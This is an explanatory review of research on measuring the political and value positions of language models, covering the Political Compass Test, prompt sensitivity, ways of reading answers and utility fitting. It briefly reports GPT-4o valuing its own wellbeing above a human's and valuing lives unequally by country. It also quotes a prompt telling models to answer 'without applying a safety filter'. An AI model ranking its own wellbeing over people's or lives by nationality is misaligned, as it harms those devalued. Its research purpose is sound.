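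In January 2024 the researchers gave the statements and options to ten models at temperature zero, without telling them to choose one. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and Zephyr never chose an option. Mistral 7B v0.1 chose most often, on 75.8% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that contained no valid choice. In 95% of them the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, in 63% it argued both sides, and in only 6% it refused.

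The researchers then pressed the models to choose, using prompts that ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models chose an answer for at least 80.6% of the statements. GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned terrible consequences. A score from a forced test may therefore describe a position that the model takes only when the prompt demands an answer.

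Röttger and colleagues tested ten wordings of the question that introduces the 62 statements, keeping the statements themselves unchanged. They used the two models that complied best, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5 (version 1106). GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. The gap between the furthest wordings was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral with 14. The broad result was stable, as both models scored on the economic left and the libertarian side under all ten wordings.

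The researchers also had the two models write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. If the models had been answering at random, some changes should have gone in each direction. The one-way pattern suggests a bias, either towards agreeing with a listed statement or towards disagreeing in free text.

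### Are opinions less stable than facts?

A model might change its answers under rewording because it handles multiple-choice questions badly. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues checked for this in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026) by making the same changes to opinion questions and to questions that have a correct answer. The factual questions came from MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and CulturalBench-Easy (knowledge of cultures). The opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench (items from value questionnaires) and the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero and made every model pick one labelled option. The paper doesn't give the models' versions or sizes, so readers can't tell how current or capable they were.

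For each item and each kind of change, the researchers calculated a consistency ratio:

consistency = number of variants that give the commonest answer / number of valid variants.

If a model answers eight paraphrases of an item with "agree" five times, "disagree" twice and "strongly agree" once, its consistency is 5/8, or 0.625, the share of answers that match the most common one. With four options, this ratio can't fall below 0.25, because the most common answer always makes up at least a quarter of the total. The ratio also doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers it as much as a change to "strongly disagree".

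| What changes | Factual items | Opinion items |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing, capitals and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as 1 or I in place of A | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Instruction, paraphrased | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Instruction, in a logically equivalent form | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Single words, replaced by near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
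| **Average** | **0.849** | **0.787** |

Opinion items were less consistent than factual items under every kind of change, but the size of the gap varied widely. Replacing words with synonyms produced almost no gap, while changes to order and layout together accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gap. The effect of each kind of change also varied by model, and reordering affected Qwen least. The paper needs careful reading because one set of statistical results, presented as covering each dataset as a whole, is identical to the results for Gemma alone.

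The figures for option order are hard to believe as they stand. If a model picks the correct answer in 70% of the reordered versions of a factual item, its most common answer must cover at least 70% of the versions, so its consistency is at least 0.7. Average consistency across all items therefore can't be lower than the share of correct answers. A consistency of 0.485 would mean that the models got fewer than half of the reordered questions right. Models from these families usually do much better on such questions, unless they are very small.

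The most likely explanation is that the researchers compared the letters the models chose rather than the contents of the options. Consider a statement shown with four options in five orders: the original, its reverse and the three rotations. A model that always chooses "agree" answers C, B, B, A and D. Its consistency is 1 if we compare contents but 0.4 if we compare letters. A model that always chooses the letter A scores 1 on letters and 0.4 on contents. So either model could produce a low figure, depending on whether letters or contents are compared.

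Kamal and colleagues write that they tracked the correct answer through the reordering "when one exists", but they don't explain what they tracked for opinion items, which have no correct answer. Until someone rescores the answers, the 0.328 shouldn't count as evidence that reordering the options changes models' opinions. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 for factual items and 0.86 for opinion items. The factual average is still higher, but by less than five points, and nearly half of that difference comes from layout.

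Du and colleagues found separate evidence that order matters, at least in one small model. They gave Llama-3-8B scenarios with two possible courses of action. When they changed the order of the options, the model chose the same action in 44.6% of cases and the same value in 52%, both close to chance. When they changed only the labels, it made the same choice in about 87% of cases. The model tended to pick the second option regardless of its content.

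### Format changes in larger models

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models that were among the strongest of their time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They examined the claim that a model is "aligned" with a particular culture. They took this to require that the model's answers be stable, that its answers on some topics predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can steer it towards a given country's views.

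One study tested stability with 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection that had four-point answer scales. It reversed the options, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number or the words. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two studies that used different formats could therefore place the same model near different countries.

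Khan and colleagues also tested stability with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs, for example one with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone, and the models rated them. Using four, five or six steps on the rating scale made little difference. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results a lot, especially for pairs that contrasted long-term and short-term thinking. The researchers count this as instability, but asking for reasons is more than a surface change. The model then rates the letters after writing out its own analysis, and a person who thought longer might also change her mind. The researchers also had the models answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and treated the choice of role as trivial. It's not obvious that these ratings should agree, since people in these roles want different things from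 a cover letter.

In the test of prediction across topics, five models each answered a 24-question survey in the role of people from 13 countries, 65 countries in all. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did hardly better than chance. The same was true of the real countries' scores, so the problem applies to short surveys in general and isn't specific to language models. The models' results are also hard to interpret because each country was played by only one model, so differences between countries may be due to differences between the models.

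In the steering test, the models were prompted to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. After software had optimised the prompt using real survey answers, the ratio was still 1.94. The comparison is harsh because each country's position is an average, and averages tend to lie close together near the middle of the scale. A real French respondent might also be further from the French average than the German average is.

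Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they asked GPT-4o about pairs of countries on a four-step scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

### A study that found models consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, including controversial ones such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as national parks. Paraphrases and translations brought the total to about 8,000 questions. They checked whether a model gave the same answer to paraphrases of one question, and whether it took the same side on related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable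 and whether it should be legal. They also compared each model's multiple-choice answers with its open-ended ones, and its answers in different languages.

The larger models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were fairly consistent on all these measures. On an inconsistency scale where a complete reversal between two options scores about 0.46, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions, compared with 0.29 for the 84 people who answered such questions. Llama 3 was perfectly consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia is legitimate, since a person can accept euthanasia morally and still oppose legalising it. Models were somewhat less consistent in open answers than in multiple choice.

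The comparison with people favors the models, because Moore and colleagues used the models' answer probabilities but only people's final answers. Suppose a model's probability for "yes" drops from 0.55 to 0.45 when the wording changes. Its most likely answer changes, but its inconsistency score is less than a tenth of the maximum, 0.46. A person who wavered just as slightly and changed her answer would get the maximum score.

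Surprisingly, Llama 3's base model was more consistent across related questions than the post-trained version. It averaged 0.12 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency. A model that gives every option the same probability on every question would also score 0, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models come close to this once the order of the options is averaged out. The base model could therefore have scored as consistent because it had little preference among the options on any question.

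Moore and colleagues' results contradict Khan and colleagues' less sharply than the titles suggest, because the two teams changed different things. Moore and colleagues mostly changed the wording of two-sided questions, while Khan and colleagues reversed four-point numbered scales, where a model's answer can move one step without changing sides. Kamal and colleagues found the same contrast within one study, where paraphrasing disrupted the results less than changing the layout or labels did.

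Measured stability also depends on whether a researcher looks at single answers or averages. If a rewording shifts ten answers on a 40-item scale by one step each in random directions, the shifts mostly cancel, and the average typically moves by about 0.08. If a reversed scale shifts all ten in the same direction, the average moves by 0.25. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' paraphrases barely moved the average scores of eight much newer models, but individual answers may still have changed.

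Model size explains some of the remaining differences. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), Shen, Singh and colleagues put 206 World Values Survey questions to open models using three prompt styles: a plain prompt, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They read the answers from the probabilities of the letters. Llama 3.1 8B gave a different answer in 60% of comparisons between styles, and the 70B version in 22%. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 32% at 7B and 14% at 72B. Moore and colleagues also saw order bias in most models below 34 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but Du and colleagues found that it strongly preferred the second option, so the bias seems to depend on the questions even within one model. Larger size doesn't eliminate the problem, since the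 five models in Khan and colleagues' study were all large.

### How the researcher reads the answer

A model's answer can also appear to change when the prompt stays the same, because researchers use several methods to turn its output into an answer. Shen and colleagues compared three common ones.

- **Token likelihood** uses the answer probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B".
- **Sequence perplexity** uses the probability of the whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree". Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long options aren't penalised for their length.
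- **Text generation** lets the model write its reply, ten times in this study, and counts the options it chooses.

These methods can select different answers for the same model and prompt. As a simple example, suppose each option is a label followed by one word. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to label A and 0.4 to label B, so token likelihood selects A. The word that completes the option has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. The geometric means are √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49 for A and √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60 for B, so sequence perplexity selects B.

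All three methods gave unstable answers when the researchers changed the prompt style, the labels or the order of the options. Sequence perplexity was the most stable overall, but this may be partly a result of how it is calculated. Once a model has written "A", the rest of the option is easy to predict because the model only has to copy it from the prompt. If the labels have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and three near-certain tokens follow each, the geometric mean turns the preference into roughly 0.76 and 0.24. This flattening leaves the probabilities less room to change. That fits the results, in which sequence perplexity made the probabilities change less for every model but reduced the number of changed answers only for some. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless as a measurement.

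Measuring answers by token likelihood requires choosing the right token. "A" and " A" with a space in front are different tokens, and some models, such as Bloomz, put most of their probability on the version with the space. Scoring the wrong one could change more than half of the answers. The researchers also tried to correct for each model's bias towards certain labels by rotating the options and estimating how much probability each label received regardless of content. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the rate of changed answers between prompt styles from 60% to 27%, but ten of the 13 models they corrected still had rates above 20%.

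They then tested whether any of the readings predicted how the models would rate possible responses to everyday situations. GPT-4 wrote the situations to match the survey questions. In one, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and a model that rates family as very important ought to favour preparing a room over finding a care home nearby. The correlations between survey answers and these ratings were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for the more capable models, and close to zero or negative for some weaker ones. The reading that predicted best varied by model, so this test doesn't settle which one to trust.

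Researchers who use generated text have more choices to make. They can set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) or sample many replies, and they can ask for a bare number or let the model reason first. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tried all four combinations on 143 World Values Survey questions with four small models. He measured the average squared difference between each model's answers and a country's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

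| Squared difference from US answers | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

With reasoning and sampling, Mistral 7B looks about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another, but when greedy decoding replaces sampling, it looks much further from them than Iran is from Germany. Sampling brought the models closer to the US in every comparison. Reasoning had a less consistent effect. Combined with sampling, it moved three of the models closer to the US and EuroLLM further away.

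Libovický recommends reasoning with sampling, partly because it is closer to how people use these models. But a smaller distance between a model's answers and people's doesn't mean the measurement is more accurate, because averages of many answers tend to be near the middle of the scale, where national averages also lie. If people average 0.5 on a question and a model answers 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half, its sampled average matches theirs exactly, though it never answers 0.5. Greedy decoding would give 0.3 or 0.7 and show a difference.

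He also compared how answers to different questions go together, for instance whether respondents who want a larger role for religion also hold traditional views about mothers. On this measure, the order of the settings reversed for Mistral 7B. The setting that brought its average answers closest to Americans' gave a distance of 1.62, compared with 1.17 when it gave sampled numbers without reasoning. The largest distance between any two countries he compared was 0.95. As with Rozen and colleagues' repeated runs, the gap from human patterns is weak evidence against a model having values, but it shows that matching a population's average answers is not the same as answering like the population.

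Sampling also takes many repetitions to give stable results. In Libovický's experiments, the squared difference settled after about 100 complete questionnaires, and a measure that compares whole distributions of answers took several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. With many closed models, researchers have little choice but to sample, because the companies don't release the full token probabilities.

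## How much of a Political Compass score comes from the model: a worked case

Many claims about the politics of language models rest on the Political Compass Test. Its makers launched it in 2001 because they thought the usual left–right line confused economics with social attitudes. The test therefore gives each respondent two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

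Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, were among the first to give the test to a wide range of models. They tested 14, from BERT to GPT-4, and found them in all four quarters of the compass. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words, so the researchers had them complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". The other models wrote a reply, and a separate program judged whether the reply agreed with the statement. The researchers also trained two of the models further on partisan text. This generally moved the scores in the expected direction, though usually not far, so the scores evidently respond to what a model has learned. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums.

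Most later models have scored left and libertarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined how much such a score depends on how the researcher asks the questions.

### From 62 answers to two coordinates

The test's website doesn't publish the rule that turns the 62 answers into coordinates, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it. They submitted 372 complete sets of random answers and recorded the coordinates the site returned. They assumed that each answer adds a fixed number of points, and estimated those points from 322 of the sets. The estimates predicted the coordinates of the other 50 sets with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

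In this reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and none affects both. The remaining statement, which says that a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, affects neither. The researchers confirmed this by changing the answer to it on the website. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different, earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social statements.

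Switching an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, or the social score by 0.47. Across the 18 economic and 43 social questions, these shifts add up to about 20 points per axis, which is its full width. A few stray answers distort the economic score more because each economic answer counts for more than twice as much as a social one. Someone who answered at random would typically land about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 points on the social axis.

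To score a model, Debevc and colleagues show it one statement with four labelled options and read the answer probabilities of the labels. They then average the points for the four answers, weighted by those probabilities. Take an invented economic statement whose answers are worth −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6 points. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the statement contributes

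0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.28 points.

The contributions of the 18 economic statements add up to the economic coordinate. The social coordinate works the same way.

### A model that ignores the statements

Agreeing moves the economic score to the right on nine statements and to the left on the other nine. The social statements are less balanced, since agreeing moves the social score in one direction on 31 of them and in the other direction on 12. Their wording shows that agreement is usually the authoritarian answer, as with "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes". In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified all 62 statements by hand and counted 25 social statements on which agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer and 10 on which it is the left-wing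 or libertarian one.

A model that strongly agreed with everything would therefore stay near zero on the economic axis, where the statements cancel out. On the social axis, 19 statements would be left over, each worth about half of 0.47 points, for a total of roughly +4.5. Debevc and colleagues report nearly this result, (0, +4.36), for a model that always picks the first option. They say this option is "strongly disagree", but that appears to be a slip. Strongly disagreeing with everything would put the model about as far on the libertarian side, so their figure fits a list that begins with "strongly agree".

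The official test lists "strongly disagree" as the first answer option. A model that habitually picks the first option would therefore score as libertarian regardless of the statements' content. Language models usually score as both libertarian and economically left-wing, and this habit could explain only the libertarian result, because it leaves the economic score near zero.

The same imbalance casts doubt on one of Feng and colleagues' results. The models they tested were on average 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis but only 0.87 on the economic axis. They suggested that this was because people discuss social issues more than economic ones on social media. But a general tendency to agree or disagree would also move the social score without changing the economic score.

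Debevc and colleagues remove position and label bias by averaging over four orderings: the original, one with the answers reversed, one with the labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that always answers "A" selects "strongly disagree" in two orderings and "strongly agree" in the other two, so its average lands at the centre. The same happens to a model that always picks the first option listed.

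The four orderings can't remove a habit of agreeing, because a model can choose "agree" in all of them. One of the study's optional introductions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing, this introduction was associated with social scores between 0.59 and 3.12 points more authoritarian, in all twelve combinations of model and reasoning mode. Agreement that one's own race has superior qualities rose by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement that astrology accurately explains many things rose by 1.20. The increase for astrology suggests that the models had become more likely to agree with any statement, rather than more authoritarian.

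Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the test's wording makes left-leaning scores more convincing, because a tendency to agree with statements would push models to the right. In April 2026 they gave the test to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Their own scoring method averages the responses to all the political statements on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six models scored left of center, from −0.42 for Llama to −1.23 for DeepSeek and Gemini.

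Their argument fails for a model that tends to disagree, because the same wording would push its score to the left. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models chose the two "disagree" options slightly more often than the two "agree" options. Still, even a model that strongly disagreed with everything would score only about −0.5 on Törnberg and Schimmel's scale. Five of Törnberg and Schimmel's six models scored below −1, so they must have responded to at least some of the content. Only Llama's score could come entirely from a habit of disagreeing.

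### Separating two kinds of variation

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models from 2025: Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They ran the test in all 14 languages it is available in and at three levels of numerical precision (lower precision saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits). They also varied the introduction, the instruction, the type of label, the four orderings, and whether the statement or the options came first.

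These choices give 13,440 possible prompts for a model that isn't playing a role. The researchers sampled 300 for each model at each level of precision, balanced so that each language appeared about 21 times and each ordering about 75 times. They ran the complete 62-statement test with each sampled prompt.

This design lets them divide the variation in a score into two parts. If C is a coordinate and s is a way of prompting, then

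Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

The total variance equals the variance of the answer at a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts, plus the variance of the average answer across prompts. The first part arises because the model spreads its probability over several answers, and the second comes from the researcher's choice of prompt.

For an invented example, suppose a model's economic score can only be −4 or 0, and a researcher uses two prompts equally often.

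| Invented numbers | Chance of −4 | Chance of 0 | Average score | Variance at this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60% | 40% | −2.4 | 3.84 |
| Prompt B | 40% | 60% | −1.6 | 3.84 |

The average variance at a fixed prompt is 3.84. The two average scores are 0.4 above and below −2, so the variance across prompts is 0.4², or 0.16. The total variance is 4.00, and 96% of it comes from the model's uncertainty at a fixed prompt.

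At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it scores −4 on every run of prompt A and 0 on every run of prompt B. The variance at a fixed prompt falls to zero and the variance across prompts rises to 4.00, which leaves the total unchanged. A researcher who used only prompt A would see −4 every time and might conclude that the model held a firm left-wing position, when it had only a slight preference that another prompt would reverse.

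Debevc and colleagues found this trade-off in real models when they recalculated the scores of the four largest at temperatures from 0 to 2. The total variation stayed roughly constant. As the temperature fell, the answers became more definite but depended more on the prompt. The effect was strong in Qwen and weak in Gemma, whose probabilities were already concentrated on one answer.

The researchers recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they say it maximises the differences between the political roles they had the models play. In their results, however, those differences were largest at a temperature of zero and shrank steadily as the temperature rose. A better reason is that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, so the researcher can see how uncertain the model is.

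### The language of the question

Language was one of the strongest influences on the score, often shifting a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Numerical precision made little difference to the larger models' scores. A language shift of this size could change the order of two models with similar scores but would rarely move a model across the compass. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an average economic score of −2.73, which would still be negative after a shift of 0.8 points.

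Debevc and colleagues think the models apply much the same political ideas in every language, and that differences in translation and in the probabilities of particular words shift the scores slightly. When the models played political roles, the roles usually kept their relative positions in every language. The shifts don't suggest that a model adopts the politics of each language's speakers. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could change scores about as much as French or German.

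Gurgurov and colleagues reported larger contrasts between languages. They gave the test to seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, using 11 wordings of the question in each of 14 languages. English scores were among the most left-wing and libertarian. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian scores were often closer to the centre, and Aya Expanse 8B was on the authoritarian right in Turkish. However, the researchers always listed "strongly disagree" first, so if a model's preference for the first or last option varied with the language, that variation would look like a political difference. Missing answers are another problem, as Aya Expanse 32B gave no usable answer to at least about a quarter of the Persian statements.

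They also found that larger models had more pairs of languages with statistically different scores. On the social axis, the count rose from 28 of 91 pairs for Aya Expanse 8B to 53 for the 32B version. They suggest that larger models develop more finely distinguished political views in each language, but the 32B model's scores were closer together across languages. More likely, its scores varied less from one wording to the next, which made smaller differences between languages statistically detectable.

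An older result shows the danger of relying on one run. Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, gave the test to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 languages. ChatGPT was left-wing and libertarian in 13 of them, including English at (−4.13, −5.49), but scored (0.25, 2.26) in Persian. The researchers asked ChatGPT each question only once because they believed it always gave the same reply. They asked Gemini seven times and took its most common answer, and its Persian score was also left-wing and libertarian, at (−3.00, −3.33).

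### When a score near the centre means nothing

A moderate person scores near the centre of the compass, and so does a model that guesses. To distinguish the two, Debevc and colleagues calculated how often the model's most likely answer to a statement was left or libertarian. Two of the four answers lie on each side, so guessing gives 0.50. On the social axis, they averaged the 31 statements and the 12 statements separately so that a model couldn't score above 0.50 by always disagreeing.

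| Model, with no role assigned | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic statements. These strong answers had no consistent direction, so they cancelled out. The coordinate alone would not distinguish this pattern from moderate answers.

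The figures rise with model size in both families. Gurgurov and colleagues also found that larger models scored further to the left and more libertarian. Part of this trend may occur because the smallest models hardly respond to the content of the statements, so they can't show a political lean even if their training would favour one. The trend may therefore overstate how much more ideological models become as they grow.

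Even the highest figure, Gemma 3 27B's 0.71, shows only a tendency to lean left. The model's most likely answer pointed left on about 13 of the 18 economic statements and right on the other five.

### Writing an answer before choosing one

Debevc and colleagues also ran an English version of the test in which the model first replied in its own words. They then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four labels. The chosen label matched the position stated in the reply in 95.0% of the cases where both were clear, but in only 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B.

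When the models wrote before answering, their scores moved further to the left and towards the libertarian side. In ordinary chat, the average shift was 0.65 points on the economic axis and 0.72 on the social axis. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before replying, their scores differed from their direct-answer scores by 1.91 points on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis.

These comparisons are weak because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two versions of the test. For ordinary chat, the shift could be zero once the analysis allows for differences between models. The larger shift with reasoning is better supported. However, subtracting one average from the other would exaggerate the effect of reasoning, because the ordinary chat average includes Gemma and the reasoning average doesn't.

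The comparison of Qwen with and without its reasoning mode had many more matched prompts. Reasoning moved the economic score left by only 0.33 points, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.56. The social score moved by 0.20 points on average, but it moved in the opposite direction for Qwen 3 8B.

With reasoning, the social scores also varied less from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation typically 0.56 times as large. These steadier scores can't be treated as more accurate measurements of the same position, because the position had moved. The two modes also used different temperatures and length limits, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused either change.

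### Left of what?

A model with an economic score of −3 is to the left of the test's zero point, but not necessarily to the left of voters, because zero is not the average of any population. The website's makers reject the suggestion that they should "blow with prevailing political winds" by narrowing the test's range. A fixed range makes results from different years comparable, but the centre stays put even when public opinion moves. Debevc and colleagues add that the statements have hardly changed since 2001, so some no longer divide people and newer disputes are missing.

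Some statements also measure things other than a preference between left and right. The astrology statement counts towards a score, though Törnberg and Schimmel classify it as non-political. A model's score moves left if it agrees that politicians should heed the warnings of climate science, and towards the libertarian side if it rejects the claim that its own race is superior. Calling these answers biased requires a standard that the coordinates don't supply, such as the public's opinions, equal treatment of rival parties, or the evidence on the question.

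*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, but accepts that it doesn't capture open-ended political reasoning. It also cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on other questionnaires. This defence is reasonable for comparing models tested with the same range of prompts, if the gap between them is larger than the variation from prompting. The defence doesn't show how far a model's views are from the public's, or in which direction.

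*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses voting records as an outside standard, replacing the 62 statements with thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It includes every motion voted on in a given period, so no expert selects the issues. A researcher can then report which parties a model tends to vote with, without deciding where the political centre lies.

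## Forced choices and trade-offs

A model can agree with every value in a questionnaire, much as the nine models in Li and colleagues' study agreed with three rival worldviews. Making the model choose between two conflicting values is more informative, because the choice shows which value took priority in that case. Forced choices also avoid the problem that some models rate everything higher than others do.

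The drawback of forced choices is that they produce an answer even when the model has no preference. Much of the dispute about these studies is over how to tell such answers from real priorities.

### From pairs of outcomes to utilities

The boldest claim based on forced choices comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that large models have coherent value systems and that these grow more coherent as the models become more capable.

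The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to reply with only the letter. They usually sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then swapped the outcomes and asked again. The share of answers favouring one outcome, across both orders, estimates the probability that the model prefers it to the other.

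The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so a program started with a random set of pairs. It then added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

The researchers then fitted a *random utility model*, which treats the value of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. In the version they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and

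P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.2. If both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 87% of the time. If both have a spread of 1, it should choose x about 71% of the time.

Utilities can be fitted to any set of choices, so the researchers checked how well the utilities described the choices. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, because no ranking can reproduce one. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The rate was below 1% in the largest of the 23 models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting, and these predictions were more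 accurate for larger models.

Newer models give the same result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes from four domains: religions, countries, animal species and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

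### Exchange rates between lives

The result that drew the most attention was a set of prices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries, then fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Two such curves give an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. From GPT-4o's answers, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also reported that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

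These rates are more fragile than the rankings behind them. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

N = exp( (b(Japan) − b(US)) / a ).

A model that responds weakly to the number of people saved will seem to have extreme national preferences. For example, two hypothetical models might each prefer one Japanese life to one American life by 1.15 units of utility. If each utility has a spread of 1, both would choose the Japanese life 79% of the time. The first model has a slope of 1, which gives an exchange rate of 3.2. The second is equally partial to Japan but responds less to the number of people saved. Its slope is 0.5, which gives a rate of 10. Mazeika and colleagues left out curves that fitted badly, but a shallow curve can fit well.

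### What an orderly ranking leaves open

Any rule that gives each outcome a score and picks the higher one will produce choices without cycles. A program that always chose the longer description would pass both checks above. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out many such surface rules for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the option labels, or put the question after a long software engineering task.

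Rules that depend on the content are harder to exclude. The model chooses which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that the people in the other option will die. It could therefore compare the options as pieces of news. News that someone in a rich country has been saved from famine also implies that a rich country has a famine, so a reader who valued all lives equally might still find it the worse news.

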